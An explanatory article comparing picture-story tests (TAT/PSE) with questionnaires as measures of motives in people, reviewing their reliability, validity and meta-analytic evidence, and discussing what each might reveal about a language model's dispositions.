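# Stories versus questionnaires as tests of an AI system's dispositions

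## What the two methods are and what they are meant to find

Psychologists have two old ways of measuring what motivates a person. One is to ask directly, with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves. Their answers are called self-reports. The other is to show people ambiguous pictures, have them make up a story about each, and count certain kinds of content in the stories. Asking for a story and drawing inferences from its content is called narrative elicitation. Its best-known form is the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Morgan and Murray published in 1935. Researchers today mostly use a descendant, the Picture Story Exercise (PSE), in which people write their stories and scorers mark them according to a fixed manual.

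People who say they love being in charge are, on the whole, little more likely than others to write stories full of characters taking charge. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2001), in *Assessment of Implicit Motives With a Research Version of the TAT*, compared story-writing with questionnaires in German university students and found almost no relation between the two, as earlier American studies had. Researchers now face the same puzzle with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they have begun giving them both kinds of test. A model will fill in a questionnaire and write a story about two people in an office, but researchers then have to decide what each output is evidence of.

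### Dispositions, traits, values and motives

Both methods are meant to find dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way across situations. Something can have a disposition without having a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, which uses a conditional, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

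That analysis faces apparent counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears someone strike it, the dish breaks when struck and so mimics fragility. Philosophers still disagree about how to repair the conditional, or whether it needs repair. Either way, behaviour in a single setting can mislead anyone trying to measure a disposition, because it can hide the disposition or imitate it.

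Psychologists further divide human dispositions into traits and values. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi describe a trait as a relatively stable pattern of behaviour, thought and emotion, and a value as a broad life goal that a person finds important. For example, someone must do creative things to have the trait of creativity. People who value creativity think it matters and would like to be creative, whether or not they ever act on it. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values is the most widely used, adds that values extend beyond particular actions and situations and become charged with feeling when activated. Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies and found that traits and values are related in sensible ways, but mostly not strongly.

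In *Implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues (2010) define the motives that story tests measure as capacities to find certain kinds of incentive rewarding and certain kinds of disincentive unpleasant. Most research concerns the needs for achievement, affiliation and power. People with a strong need for power enjoy having an effect on others and hate losing to them.

For example, a woman who usually ends up running meetings has the trait of dominance. A colleague who thinks authority is one of the important things in life values power, even if he never runs anything. Someone who feels a small thrill whenever his remark changes somebody's mind has the power motive, whatever he believes about authority.

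Psychologists call a motive implicit when they infer it from story content, and they hold that it works without the person's awareness. An explicit motive is one that people ascribe to themselves in a questionnaire. Winter and colleagues (1998), in *Traits and Motives*, treat traits, measured by questionnaires, and motives, measured through stories, as two fundamentally different elements of personality. Labels like these could be circular, because if "implicit motive" meant only "whatever the stories yield", no finding could ever show that a motive inferred from stories was wrong.

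### One office, two tests

A hypothetical test-taker, Marta, fills in a questionnaire that includes the statement "I like to be in charge", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She circles 2. She answers nine similar statements in much the same way, and her average is a low 2.1.

Then she looks at a picture of two people at a desk and writes:

> Ruth had called the meeting. She put the new plan on the desk and told Daniel that his team would report to her from Monday. He objected, and she kept talking until he gave way. He had gone pale. At the door she offered to help him with the handover. That night she went over the figures again, because she wanted this to be the best launch the firm had ever had.

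Coding means using written rules to mark a text like this for defined kinds of content. Schultheiss and Brunstein used a manual by the psychologist David Winter, under which a scorer marks power whenever a character shows a concern with having an impact on others. This includes controlling, influencing, impressing or helping them, and stirring their emotions. A scorer would mark "told Daniel that his team would report to her" and "kept talking until he gave way". "Offered to help him" probably counts as well, but friendly and nurturing acts belong under affiliation, and a scorer needs practice to tell the two apart. The wish for "the best launch the firm had ever had" goes under achievement. Marta's story therefore has three marks for power, although she has just said that she does not much like being in charge.

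The raw count of marks depends partly on the story's length and on the picture. Longer stories have room for more marks. Schultheiss and Brunstein found a correlation of .42 between word count and power score among their 428 writers, so they removed the effect of length statistically. The picture matters even more. Stories about a ship's captain averaged 1.16 power marks, while those about an architect at his desk averaged only 0.22. A count of three is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other people wrote about the same picture.

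### Agreement, reliability and validity in numbers

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores go together, and it runs from −1 to 1. If four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a questionnaire and, in the same order, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the stories, r is 1. If their story scores are 8, 6, 4 and 2, r is −1. With 4, 8, 2 and 6, r is 0, and knowing someone's questionnaire score doesn't help in guessing their story score. With 4, 2, 8 and 6, r is .6. That figure comes from multiplying each person's distance from the average on one measure by their distance from the average on the other, adding up the products to get 6, and dividing by 10, the largest total that scores with this much spread could have produced.

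Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. An r of .6 means 36%, and an r of .1 means 1%.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when the test is repeated, across its parts, and between scorers. Story tests do much better on some of these than on others. Suppose one scorer finds three power marks in Marta's story, and another finds the same three but also marks "He had gone pale" as an emotion that Ruth provoked. The usual index doubles the number of agreements and divides by the total number of marks the two scorers made, which gives 6 out of 7, or 86%. This is about the normal standard, since Schultheiss and Pang (2007) report in *Measuring implicit motives* that most coding systems require trainees to reach 85% agreement with an expert before they score real data.

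Scores from different stories by the same person agree much less. Their internal consistency is typically between .20 and .50, compared with .82 for the German dominance questionnaire that Schultheiss and Brunstein used. Repeating the whole test later gives correlations somewhere in between. Schultheiss and Pang pooled the available studies and fitted a curve in which the expected correlation between the first and second testing is 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(days), or .71 after one day, .60 after a week and about .37 after a year. They consider this satisfactory and point out that questionnaire scores decay at a similar rate.

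A test can give consistent results without being valid, just as a badly calibrated scale can give the same wrong weight every morning. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of what is meant to be the same thing. Among the 195 of Schultheiss and Brunstein's students who took both tests, the correlation between power in their stories and dominance in the questionnaire was .04, which means the two measures shared less than a fifth of one percent of their variation. The correlation was .06 for achievement and .13 for affiliation. These students were not unusual, since Schultheiss and colleagues, drawing on a 1992 review, put the average overlap between stories and self-reports at under 1%. Agreement this low may mean that at least one of the methods is a poor measure, or that the two measure different things.

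Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour that somebody measures separately. Suppose an observer counts how often each of a hundred people interrupts others in next month's meetings. If the story score correlates with that count at .30 and the questionnaire score at .05, the stories account for 9% of the variation in interrupting and the questionnaire for 0.25%, so the stories predict interrupting better. The questionnaire might still better predict who stands for election to the staff committee, so calling a test "valid" is incomplete without saying which behaviour it predicts.

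### How a language model comes to answer

In pre-training, developers give a language model an enormous body of human text and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that to continue a story well, a model must in some way represent what the characters believe and want. They show a short office story completed by a version of Claude that had only been through pre-training. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David, who has secretly wanted the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. A scorer would find plenty to mark in the story, even though nobody had yet trained the model to be an assistant.

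In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The Assistant is a persona, a character that the developers train the model to present. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training ties models to this persona only loosely. Still, a model normally takes both kinds of test as the Assistant unless the researcher instructs it otherwise. Given the questionnaire item "I like to be in charge", it produces whatever rating is likely for the Assistant.

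A model will likely give different responses to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a rating of 2 has a probability of 60%, 3 has 30% and 1 has 10%, a hundred runs of the same prompt will give roughly sixty 2s, thirty 3s and ten 1s, with an average near 2.2. A story takes hundreds of these random choices, each depending on the ones before. If an early choice makes a character dread a meeting instead of calling it, the rest of the story may be completely different, so a single story is weak evidence of the model's dispositions.

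Running a model a hundred times is not equivalent to surveying a hundred people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model chooses what to do in a social situation, repeated samples tend to converge on one action, and that even the pooled answers of models from different companies vary far less than people's preferences do. Retesting a model also differs from retesting a person. People remember their earlier answers and like to stay consistent with them, while a model that starts a fresh conversation without stored memory has no access to its earlier answers. Within one long questionnaire, though, all its earlier answers are in the text it is continuing.

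### What a disposition can be in a language model

A glass can have a disposition, such as fragility, without having feelings or an unconscious. For a language model, the simplest reading of "disposition" is statistical. A model has a disposition toward controlling behaviour if, across many situations that leave room for it and many samples from each, it behaves that way more often than comparable models do. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets us describe the pattern in a model's behaviour while leaving open whether there is a mind behind it.

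A disposition can produce different behaviour in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends but remains one persona, because the way their behaviour responds to the situation stays the same. To find this kind of pattern, one has to vary the situation deliberately, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also advises.

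*EigenBench* (2025) directly tested whether language models have stable dispositions. The experimenters gave each of five models five different instructions, one neutral and the others asking for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate character. They then scored all 25 combinations on how well their behaviour fitted a set of values. The instruction explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model explained 21%, so something about the models carried over from one character to the next. The exact split depends on how different the five characters were, and more similar characters would have left the model a larger share.

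Post-training could teach a model to disagree with every statement about liking power without changing its tendency to take over shared tasks. An instruction to play a tyrant will produce domineering text even from a model with no such tendency. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) states that outputs under the sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the disposition that produced them. This applies to both ratings and stories. The word "motive" needs particular caution, because the theory of implicit motives in humans ties them to pleasure and a lack of awareness, and a model that writes a story about power does not necessarily have either. A scorer has only a count of power imagery and needs further evidence to conclude anything more.

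### Which should be believed, and about what?

Suppose a model consistently rates "I like to be in charge" at only 2 but keeps writing stories in which a character takes over someone else's team. Which result to believe may depend on whether one wants to predict the next story it writes, how it describes itself to users, or what it will do when a company lets it run a budget.

Many psychologists who work with story tests would believe both results, because they think stories and questionnaires measure different motives, which drive different kinds of behaviour. Their critics attribute the low agreement between the two methods to a fault in the story test, whose parts hardly agree with one another. Some researchers who study models would disregard both results and judge a model by its conduct in realistic tasks. Others defend self-report if the questions concern specific situations rather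 than general statements like the one about being in charge. Some think that stories show what a model's self-report leaves out, because developers train how models describe themselves and have paid less attention to what happens in their fiction.

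## The view that stories and questionnaires measure different motives

The psychologists who built the modern story test chose stories because they doubted that people can report what drives them, so they did not expect the test to agree with questionnaires. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) pooled the available studies in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* and again found almost no agreement. This fits the view that the two methods measure different motives, but a test that measured nothing would also fail to agree with questionnaires. Supporters of the view therefore have to show that story scores respond to a motive and predict behaviour that questionnaires miss.

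### From a clinical test to a coding manual

Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan devised the Thematic Apperception Test at Harvard to uncover needs that people could not describe. A clinician showed a picture, the patient told a story about it, and the clinician interpreted the story using psychodynamic theories, which descend from Freud's. If two clinicians interpreted a story differently, the procedure included no way to decide who was right.

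David McClelland, then new to the faculty at Wesleyan University, took up the test in the late 1940s for a different purpose. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on implicit motives, trace his distrust of self-reports to his youth, when he noticed that the values people professed in church on Sunday had little to do with their behaviour during the week. He and a graduate student, John Atkinson, began by studying hunger. By Atkinson's account, they chose Murray's test because a colleague asked in passing, "Why don't you try the TAT?"

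McClelland and Atkinson first aroused the motive in only one of two groups, by testing one after a 16-hour fast and the other just after breakfast. Both groups wrote stories about pictures that suggested food. The researchers then compared the stories and based their scoring rules on the content that distinguished the two groups. For example, only the hungry people wrote about going without food and getting hold of it.

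Researchers soon applied the method to other motives. For achievement, McClelland and his colleagues had people succeed at a task, fail at it, or do both before they wrote. Atkinson (1953) describes how an experimenter could increase the pressure by urging everyone to do their best, making it clear that the tasks were timed, walking about as if checking on people's work, and remarking after the tenth task that some of them were taking a lot of time. For power, David Winter exposed one group to charismatic speeches and another to travel reports. For intimacy, which is closely related to affiliation, Dan McAdams compared stories collected from students at parties and at fraternity and sorority initiations with stories from a classroom.

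Once the rules exist, researchers no longer need to arouse the motive. They show people the pictures in a neutral setting, and if someone's stories are still full of achievement content, they infer a strong and lasting need to achieve.

The experiments show that stories respond to a temporary state, but separate evidence is needed to show that differences between people in a quiet room reflect lasting differences in motive. Hungry people write about food, but a cook who has just eaten might too. The response to a temporary state is still useful evidence. In a 2021 handbook chapter, Schultheiss and colleagues appeal to a theory of measurement on which a test is valid only if changing the attribute changes the score. The story test met that condition from the start, because researchers used the condition to choose the scoring rules.

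*An implicit motive perspective on competence* (Schultheiss and Brunstein, 2005) describes a more surprising result from a 1975 drug experiment by Bäumler. One group received a drug that increases the activity of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's pursuit of rewards. A second group received a drug that reduces that activity, and a third received a placebo. The first group's stories contained the most hope of success and the second group's the least, with the placebo group's in between. However, Bäumler scored the stories with an older German coding system, and a later attempt to validate that system by arousing the motive failed, so the result is hard to rely on.

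By 1989 researchers had moved so far from Murray's procedure that McClelland and his colleagues gave theirs its present name, the Picture Story Exercise. They mostly use different pictures from Murray's, often test people in groups, and allow about five minutes per story.

### What the scorer marks

Many researchers now use Winter's 1991 manual, which covers the three main motives in a single pass. The table gives Schultheiss and Brunstein's summary of the manual's categories, with invented examples added.

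| Motive | Content that counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Praise for a performance or a goal; winning or competing; disappointment at failure; a unique accomplishment | "It was the finest bridge anyone had designed." |
| Affiliation | Warm feelings towards others; sadness at separation; companionable activities; friendly or nurturing acts | "He missed his brother and rang him that evening." |
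| Power | Forceful action; controlling, influencing, helping or impressing others; stirring their emotions | "The captain's speech left the passengers in tears." |

Some of these boundaries are not obvious. Giving help that nobody asked for counts as power because it is a way of having an impact on someone. Achievement covers the wish to do anything well, but not the wish for money or admiration. McClelland (1971), in *The Achieving Society*, recalls young people in the late 1960s who rejected the need for achievement because they associated it with business and profit. He usually answered, "So you want to play the guitar badly?", to point out that wanting to play well is also a need for achievement.

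To correct the raw count for length, Schultheiss and Brunstein published a formula, which works only with their six pictures and their instructions. For power it is:

z = 0.22355 + 0.46867 × (power marks) − 0.00422 × (words)

The result, z, is the person's distance from the average of the 428 German students, measured in standard deviations. Suppose Marta, who rated herself low on being in charge, writes about all six pictures and produces 8 power marks in 600 words. Her score is 0.224 + 3.749 − 2.532, or about 1.44, which puts her above roughly 92% of the students if scores follow the usual bell curve. The correction for length gives a lower score to someone who also produces 8 marks but writes 900 words. That person gets 0.224 + 3.749 − 3.798, or about 0.17, which is barely above average.

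Students who wrote in a group averaged 5.64 affiliation marks, against 4.41 for those who wrote alone, and the difference remained after the correction for length. Power and achievement scores hardly differed. A test that responds to the motive should show this pattern, since early researchers gathered people in groups precisely to arouse affiliation. It also means that a high affiliation score may partly reflect the presence of other people during the test.

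### The argument of 1989

For decades McClelland and his supporters treated questionnaires as bad measures of motives, and their critics thought the same of stories. Evidence that the two measure different things had been available since 1955, when deCharms, Morrison, Reitman and McClelland gave people both kinds of test and then two tasks. Achievement content in people's stories predicted how well they solved anagrams, while the value they said they placed on achievement did not. Only the stated value predicted which achievement-related traits they ascribed to another person. Schultheiss and Brunstein write that McClelland and his associates gave these findings little weight for the next 25 years.

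McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger developed the idea into a theory in 1989, in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* They proposed that each person has two systems of motives, which differ in how they arise, what triggers them and which behaviour they influence.

#### Where the motives come from

In the theory as Thrash and Elliot (2002) describe it, implicit motives form before a child has much language, and explicit motives form later, through words. A toddler who gets one block to stay on top of another enjoys it and looks for more of the same. The toddler doesn't need to put this into words, so the adult may have no description of the motive to draw on when answering a questionnaire. Explicit motives come from what parents, teachers and friends treat as important, and from observing one's own behavior. A student who always gets top marks may conclude that she is ambitious.

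The evidence for this is suggestive at best. McClelland and Pilon reported in 1983 that five-year-olds whose parents tolerated their aggressive and sexual behaviour tended to have stronger power motives in middle adulthood. Adults with a strong affiliation motive tended to have parents who had praised them a lot, but also mothers who had responded less to their crying. Five-year-olds can already talk, so the finding about power does not show that the motive formed before language did. Schultheiss and colleagues acknowledge that detailed research on how the power motive develops is still missing, and warn against concluding that motives stop developing after childhood.

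This part of the theory has no obvious counterpart in a language model, which has no infancy before language. If a model's stories and ratings disagree, the explanation cannot be that the stories draw on something it learned before it had words. To attribute two kinds of disposition to a model, a researcher would have to show that its stories predict some of its behaviour and its ratings predict the rest.

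#### What sets them off

According to the 1989 theory, implicit motives respond to incentives in the activity itself, such as the pleasure of mastering a difficult task, while explicit motives respond to social incentives, such as being told to do well or hearing how others have done. A person with a strong implicit need to achieve should therefore try harder when the task gets harder, and someone who only thinks of himself as an achiever should try harder when somebody compares him with others.

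Brunstein and Hoyer tested both halves of this claim in 2002, in an experiment that Schultheiss and Brunstein describe in detail. They gave 88 students a story test and an achievement questionnaire, and the two scores correlated at only .08. The students then worked at a computer on a concentration task that demanded fast responses. After each block, they saw how their performance compared with their own earlier performance and with that of previous participants. The experimenters varied the two kinds of feedback independently, so a student could seem to be improving while falling behind everyone else. After six blocks, each student could either continue or switch to a task unrelated to achievement.

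Students with high story scores responded faster when they seemed to be slipping below their own record, and more slowly when they seemed to be improving on it. Story scores did not predict whether students chose to continue. Among students who seemed to be falling behind others, those who described themselves as achievement-motivated on the questionnaire were more likely to continue (r = .46), but among those who seemed to be pulling ahead, the correlation was −.05. The questionnaire did not predict speed under any kind of feedback.

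The result fits the theory very neatly, but the sample is small. The correlation of .46 presumably rests on about half of the 88 students, and with 44 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to nearly .7. The pattern is more persuasive than the numbers, because the theory predicted which score would go with which feedback and which outcome.

In a later version of the theory, implicit motives respond mainly to sights and imagined experiences, and explicit motives respond mainly to language. Klinger found in 1967 that people wrote more affiliation or achievement content after watching an experimenter behave in an affiliative or achievement-oriented way, even when they could not hear him. Schultheiss and Brunstein later assigned people goals that involved power or affiliation. Telling people the goal was not enough to engage their implicit motives. Those motives influenced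 commitment and performance only when people first imagined pursuing the goal in a guided exercise.

The theory can explain how writing could measure a largely wordless system. A picture prompts the writing, and the writer describes someone else's wishes without having to name his own.

#### What they lead people to do

The 1989 paper describes the third difference using two terms from behaviourism. Operant behaviour is what people do without a particular stimulus prompting them, such as the direction someone's career takes over twenty years. Respondent behaviour is a response to a specific demand, such as filling in a form or deciding whether to volunteer. Implicit motives should predict operant behaviour, and explicit motives should predict respondent behaviour.

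Schultheiss and Brunstein, though sympathetic to the view, object that implicit motives do respond to identifiable stimuli, since the story test itself uses pictures to bring them out. They prefer to say that implicit motives affect how people carry out an activity, including how fast and how well they learn it, while explicit motives affect judgements and decisions. Biernat's 1989 experiment fits that description. Story scores for achievement predicted performance in arithmetic but not who offered to lead a group, while questionnaire scores predicted who offered to lead but not performance in arithmetic.

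More recently, Hagemeyer, Dufner and Denissen (2016) tested this view for affiliation. They filmed people in a standard conversation with an experimenter and had the recordings coded for friendly behaviour. People with high story scores for affiliation showed more nonverbal friendliness, such as smiling, but did not disclose more about themselves. People who described themselves as affiliative in a questionnaire disclosed more but did not smile more.

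Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's description of behaviour. In a series of experiments that Schultheiss and colleagues reviewed in 2010, pairs of people competed in contests whose winners the experimenters had secretly chosen. Among men, a high power score went with a rise in testosterone after winning and a fall after losing. Among women, estradiol changed in this way. People with high power scores also became better at a sequence of movements when it led to victory and worse when it led to defeat, without realising that there was a sequence to learn. If power content in stories were only a literary habit, it would be strange for it to predict changes in hormone levels in saliva after a contest.

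In their 2021 chapter, Schultheiss and colleagues report that people with low power scores in these experiments learned better after losing than after winning. They infer that a low score can indicate an aversion to having power, and that indifference lies near the middle of the scale. On this account, a researcher would be wrong to treat a story with no power content as showing the absence of a motive.

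### How traits redirect motives

Winter and his colleagues argued in 1998 that traits channel motives: a motive determines what a person wants, and a trait influences how they pursue it. A person who has a strong power motive but dislikes being in charge, for example, still has to act on that motive somehow. The researchers tested the idea in two longitudinal studies of women who had been to college, using extraversion as the trait. Power motive and extraversion interacted in predicting important outcomes, including whether a woman went into a career that gave her influence over others. The researchers could therefore learn more from the two scores together than from adding up their separate effects.

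On this view, an extraverted woman with Marta's stories might go into politics, while a reserved one might prefer to write the reports that politicians rely on. A study that looked only at politicians would underestimate the connection with the power motive.

Researchers have found a similar dependence on what they call activity inhibition, which they measure by counting how often a writer uses negations such as "not". They interpret frequent negation as a sign of restraint. McClelland and Boyatzis found that power scores predicted the success of managers at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company 8 and 16 years after the company hired them. In this study, as in many others, the effect depended on inhibition.

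Interactions like these make the theory richer but also harder to refute. If the power motive fails to predict some behaviour, researchers can usually find a trait that might have diverted it. The claim that traits channel motives is therefore most convincing where researchers specified the trait, the motive and the outcome before looking at the data.

Researchers have also studied what happens when the two kinds of motive conflict. In a study of personal goals that Schultheiss and colleagues describe, people who made progress on goals that matched their implicit motives became happier and had fewer symptoms of depression, while people who made no progress on such goals became less happy. Progress on goals that didn't match their implicit motives made no difference to how they felt. For example, someone might spend years working towards a promotion that she sincerely says she wants, and feel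 little when she gets it.

### Spangler's meta-analysis

A single experiment can get its result by chance, and this field has produced many experiments. Spangler's *Validity of Questionnaire and TAT Measures of Need for Achievement* (1992) combined 105 studies that related achievement scores to an outcome. Spangler sorted the outcomes into operant ones, such as income and success at work, and respondent ones, such as school performance and measured intelligence, and also considered which incentives were present. The average correlations were as follows.

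| Measure of achievement motivation | Operant outcomes | Respondent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | .22 | .19 |
| Questionnaires | .13 | .15 |

Stories predicted outcomes better than questionnaires on average, which counts against the critics who had called them worthless. But under the two-system theory, stories should do better for operant outcomes and questionnaires for respondent ones, and stories did better for both. Whether the outcome was operant or respondent changed the correlations by only .03 for stories and .02 for questionnaires. Schultheiss and Brunstein write that the implicit motive predicted operant but not respondent behaviour, and that questionnaires did the reverse, but these averages don't support so strong a claim.

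The findings on incentives are better evidence for the theory. Story scores predicted outcomes particularly well when the task itself was challenging, as McClelland and his colleagues had predicted. The theory also requires questionnaires to predict better when there are social incentives, but reviewers give conflicting accounts of Spangler's results on this point. Schultheiss and colleagues report that questionnaires predicted achievement-related behaviour especially well when instructions stressed achievement, and failed to do so without such instructions. Critics of the story test report that the expected interaction did not appear. Spangler's work therefore supports the theory more firmly for stories than for questionnaires.

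*Convergence Between Thematic Apperception Test* reports that when Collins, Hanges and Locke pooled the studies of achievement motivation and entrepreneurship in 2004, stories and questionnaires predicted about equally well both who became an entrepreneur and who succeeded as one. Stories ought to have had an advantage, because running a small business offers constant challenges, quick feedback and a great deal of control, all of which appeal to people with a strong implicit need to achieve. The same people tend to do less well in large organisations, where managing means delegating and compromising.

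That is a problem for the simple version of the theory. Choosing a career is one of the most deliberate decisions people make, so the questionnaire should have predicted it better, while the stories should have better predicted performance over the years. A defender might reply that real careers mix choice and performance. People decide to start a business and then find out whether they enjoy the work, and those who don't may decide to stop. This is reasonable, but it implies that the two measures will differ mainly in laboratory tasks designed to separate them, and much less in the outcomes that most people care about.

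### How much the scores predict

Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, list more than a dozen behaviors and outcomes that are associated with story scores. People with high achievement scores take moderate risks, move up socially and succeed in business. Those with high power scores hold elected office, take large risks to get noticed and get into arguments. Those with high intimacy scores have more friendly conversations in a day. The range is impressive, but the list doesn't include the strength of the relationships.

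A correlation of .22 means that story scores account for just under 5% of the variation in outcomes. If half of a group of 200 people will do well at work, this correlation implies that about 61 of the 100 higher scorers will do well, compared with about 39 of the 100 lower scorers. With the questionnaire's correlation of .13, the figures would be roughly 57 and 43. An employer could gain something from using the story test over many hiring decisions, but would often be wrong about individual applicants.

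Stories may still add a good deal to a questionnaire, and the reason is arithmetical. When two measures hardly overlap, whatever one of them predicts comes almost entirely on top of what the other predicts. If r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the share of variation they explain together is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

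Spangler found an average correlation of .09 between stories and questionnaires. Given average correlations with the outcome of .22 for stories and .13 for questionnaires, the two together explain about 6.1% of the variance, against 1.7% for the questionnaire alone. This is only an illustration, because the three averages come from different sets of studies, but it shows that adding a story test with modest validity can more than triple the variance explained. Improving on the questionnaire alone is fairly easy, though, since any measure that is related to the outcome and unrelated to the questionnaire will do it.

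Intelligence is harder to rule out as an explanation. People with higher IQs tend to get higher achievement scores on the story test and to earn more, so intelligence, rather than motives, may explain some of the correlation between stories and income. Spangler did not examine this. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, replying to a letter that Woike and McAdams wrote in response to their critical review, said there was relatively little evidence that achievement stories predict anything beyond what intelligence predicts. They said the evidence that power and affiliation stories add something to self-reports was promising but needed more work. The objection applies less to the experiments by Brunstein and Hoyer and by Hagemeyer and colleagues than to studies of income, since it is not clear why intelligent people should speed up only when they fall behind their own record, or why they should smile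 more without saying more about themselves.

Even these critics placed story measures of achievement among the few projective measures, meaning tests that ask people to interpret something ambiguous, that met their standard for empirical support. They advised clinicians not to use such measures yet, because nobody had collected adequate norms from the general population, and without norms a clinician cannot reliably tell whether a patient's score is high.

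## The view that low agreement is a fault in the story test

Köllner and Schultheiss pooled 167 correlations from 56 samples and 6,151 people, and found that stories and questionnaires about the same motive correlate at .13 on average. The two kinds of test therefore share only 1.7% of their variation. The average correlation was .139 for achievement, .116 for affiliation and .038 for power, and the correlation for power is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

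Critics of the story test see no need for a second set of motives to explain the low agreement between stories and questionnaires, because the results of a poor test won't match those of any other test.

### Where the .13 comes from

Köllner and Schultheiss looked for studies from 1953 to 2009 in which the same people had taken a picture-story test and described their own motives in some form. They averaged the correlations within each sample, so that a study with 14 correlations would not count 14 times, and gave larger samples more weight. They also corrected for measurement error in both tests, which raised the average correlation above the uncorrected figure of .095.

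Correlations ranged from −.21 to .61 across samples, and chance explains only about 39% of the spread. Year of publication mattered most. Older studies found more agreement, and by about 2000 the expected correlation no longer differed from zero. Samples with more women showed less agreement, which the researchers had not expected and hesitated to interpret. Age made no difference. The correlation was .149 when people wrote the stories first and .086 when they filled in the questionnaire first, but too few studies put the questionnaire first to establish a difference.

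Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that selective publication explains the trend over time. Many early researchers hoped to replace the laborious story test with a questionnaire, so they had a reason to publish studies in which the two agreed and leave the rest unpublished. After McClelland and his colleagues set out the two-system theory in 1989, correlations near zero became easier to publish because they supported a well-known theory. If Köllner and Schultheiss are right, the true correlation is lower than .13.

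Large correlations may also have gone unpublished because they contradicted the theory once it predicted small ones. Köllner and Schultheiss think journals would have published such findings anyway because they would be interesting. They also found no obvious shortage of small studies with weak results, and the correlations in samples of more than 300 people clustered around zero. Selective publication in either direction would have to be severe to hide a strong relationship.

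### Stories that disagree with one another

The critics' main evidence is the story test's low internal consistency. Doris Entwisle reviewed achievement stories in 1972 and concluded that their internal consistency was mostly below .30 or .40. *Measuring Needs With the Thematic Apperception Test* (2002), by Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens, gives a median of .32 from Fineman's 1977 review.

These figures are values of Cronbach's alpha, an index that rises with the number of parts in a test and with how well they correlate. For k parts with an average correlation of r, and equal spread in their scores, it is:

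alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If people each write six stories and the scores of any two stories correlate at .07 on average, alpha is .42 / 1.35, or .31. The amount of achievement content in a person's story about an office therefore barely predicts the amount in the same person's story about a ship. Reaching an alpha of .80 would take 53 stories, or more than four hours of writing at five minutes each. Entwisle thought six pictures was probably the limit, because people get tired.

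She also argued that the test was unlikely to predict much. In classical test theory, a test cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) note in *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives* that Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb made similar points in 2000. But a reliability of .30 still allows correlations of up to about .55, well above the average of .22 that Spangler found between achievement stories and outcomes. Consistency this low makes the story test inefficient but not worthless.

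### How much agreement unreliability can hide

Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them. The usual formula for this weakening, which psychologists call attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

If the true correlation between what the two tests measure is .5, and the reliabilities are .3 for the stories and .85 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation will be .5 × √(.3 × .85), or about .25. That is half the true correlation, but still more than twice the .095 that researchers find. To reduce .5 to .095, the reliability of the stories would have to be about .04, far below even Entwisle's figures. Unreliability alone may therefore not explain the gap.

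Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Köllner and Schultheiss applied this correction to their pooled correlation. They used agreement between scorers, which averaged .857, as the story test's reliability because they consider internal consistency inappropriate for stories. This is a generous measure of reliability, since two scorers can agree perfectly about a story even if the same person would have written a quite different one for another picture.

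Applying the formula to their uncorrected .095, with their average questionnaire reliability of .747, shows how much the choice matters.

| What counts as the reliability of stories | Reliability | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between scorers | .857 | .12 |
| Same pictures a week later | .60 | .14 |
| Agreement between stories | .30 | .20 |

Even on the assumption most favourable to the critics, stories and questionnaires would share about 4% of their variation. However, the formula removes only random error. If some people agree with every statement, they will do so again next week, which makes the questionnaire look more reliable but weakens its relation to the motive.

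### Does a motive subside once a writer expresses it?

Atkinson replied that the critics were wrong to expect consistency. He argued that writing about success partly satisfies the need to achieve, just as eating reduces hunger. Someone with a strong need would therefore write a story full of achievement, then one with little, then another full one as the need built up again. He had reported this sawtooth pattern in 1950, and he and his colleagues later showed in computer simulations that a stable motive could produce inconsistent stories in this way.

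In 1982, Reuman tested Atkinson's view with 61 male students who each wrote four stories. If Atkinson was right, the test should work best for writers whose scores went up and down a lot. Among those students, achievement content correlated at .62 with the number of arithmetic problems attempted, even though alpha was −1.23. Among students with steadier scores, alpha was .42 but the correlation was only .20. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the correlations about one time in twenty.

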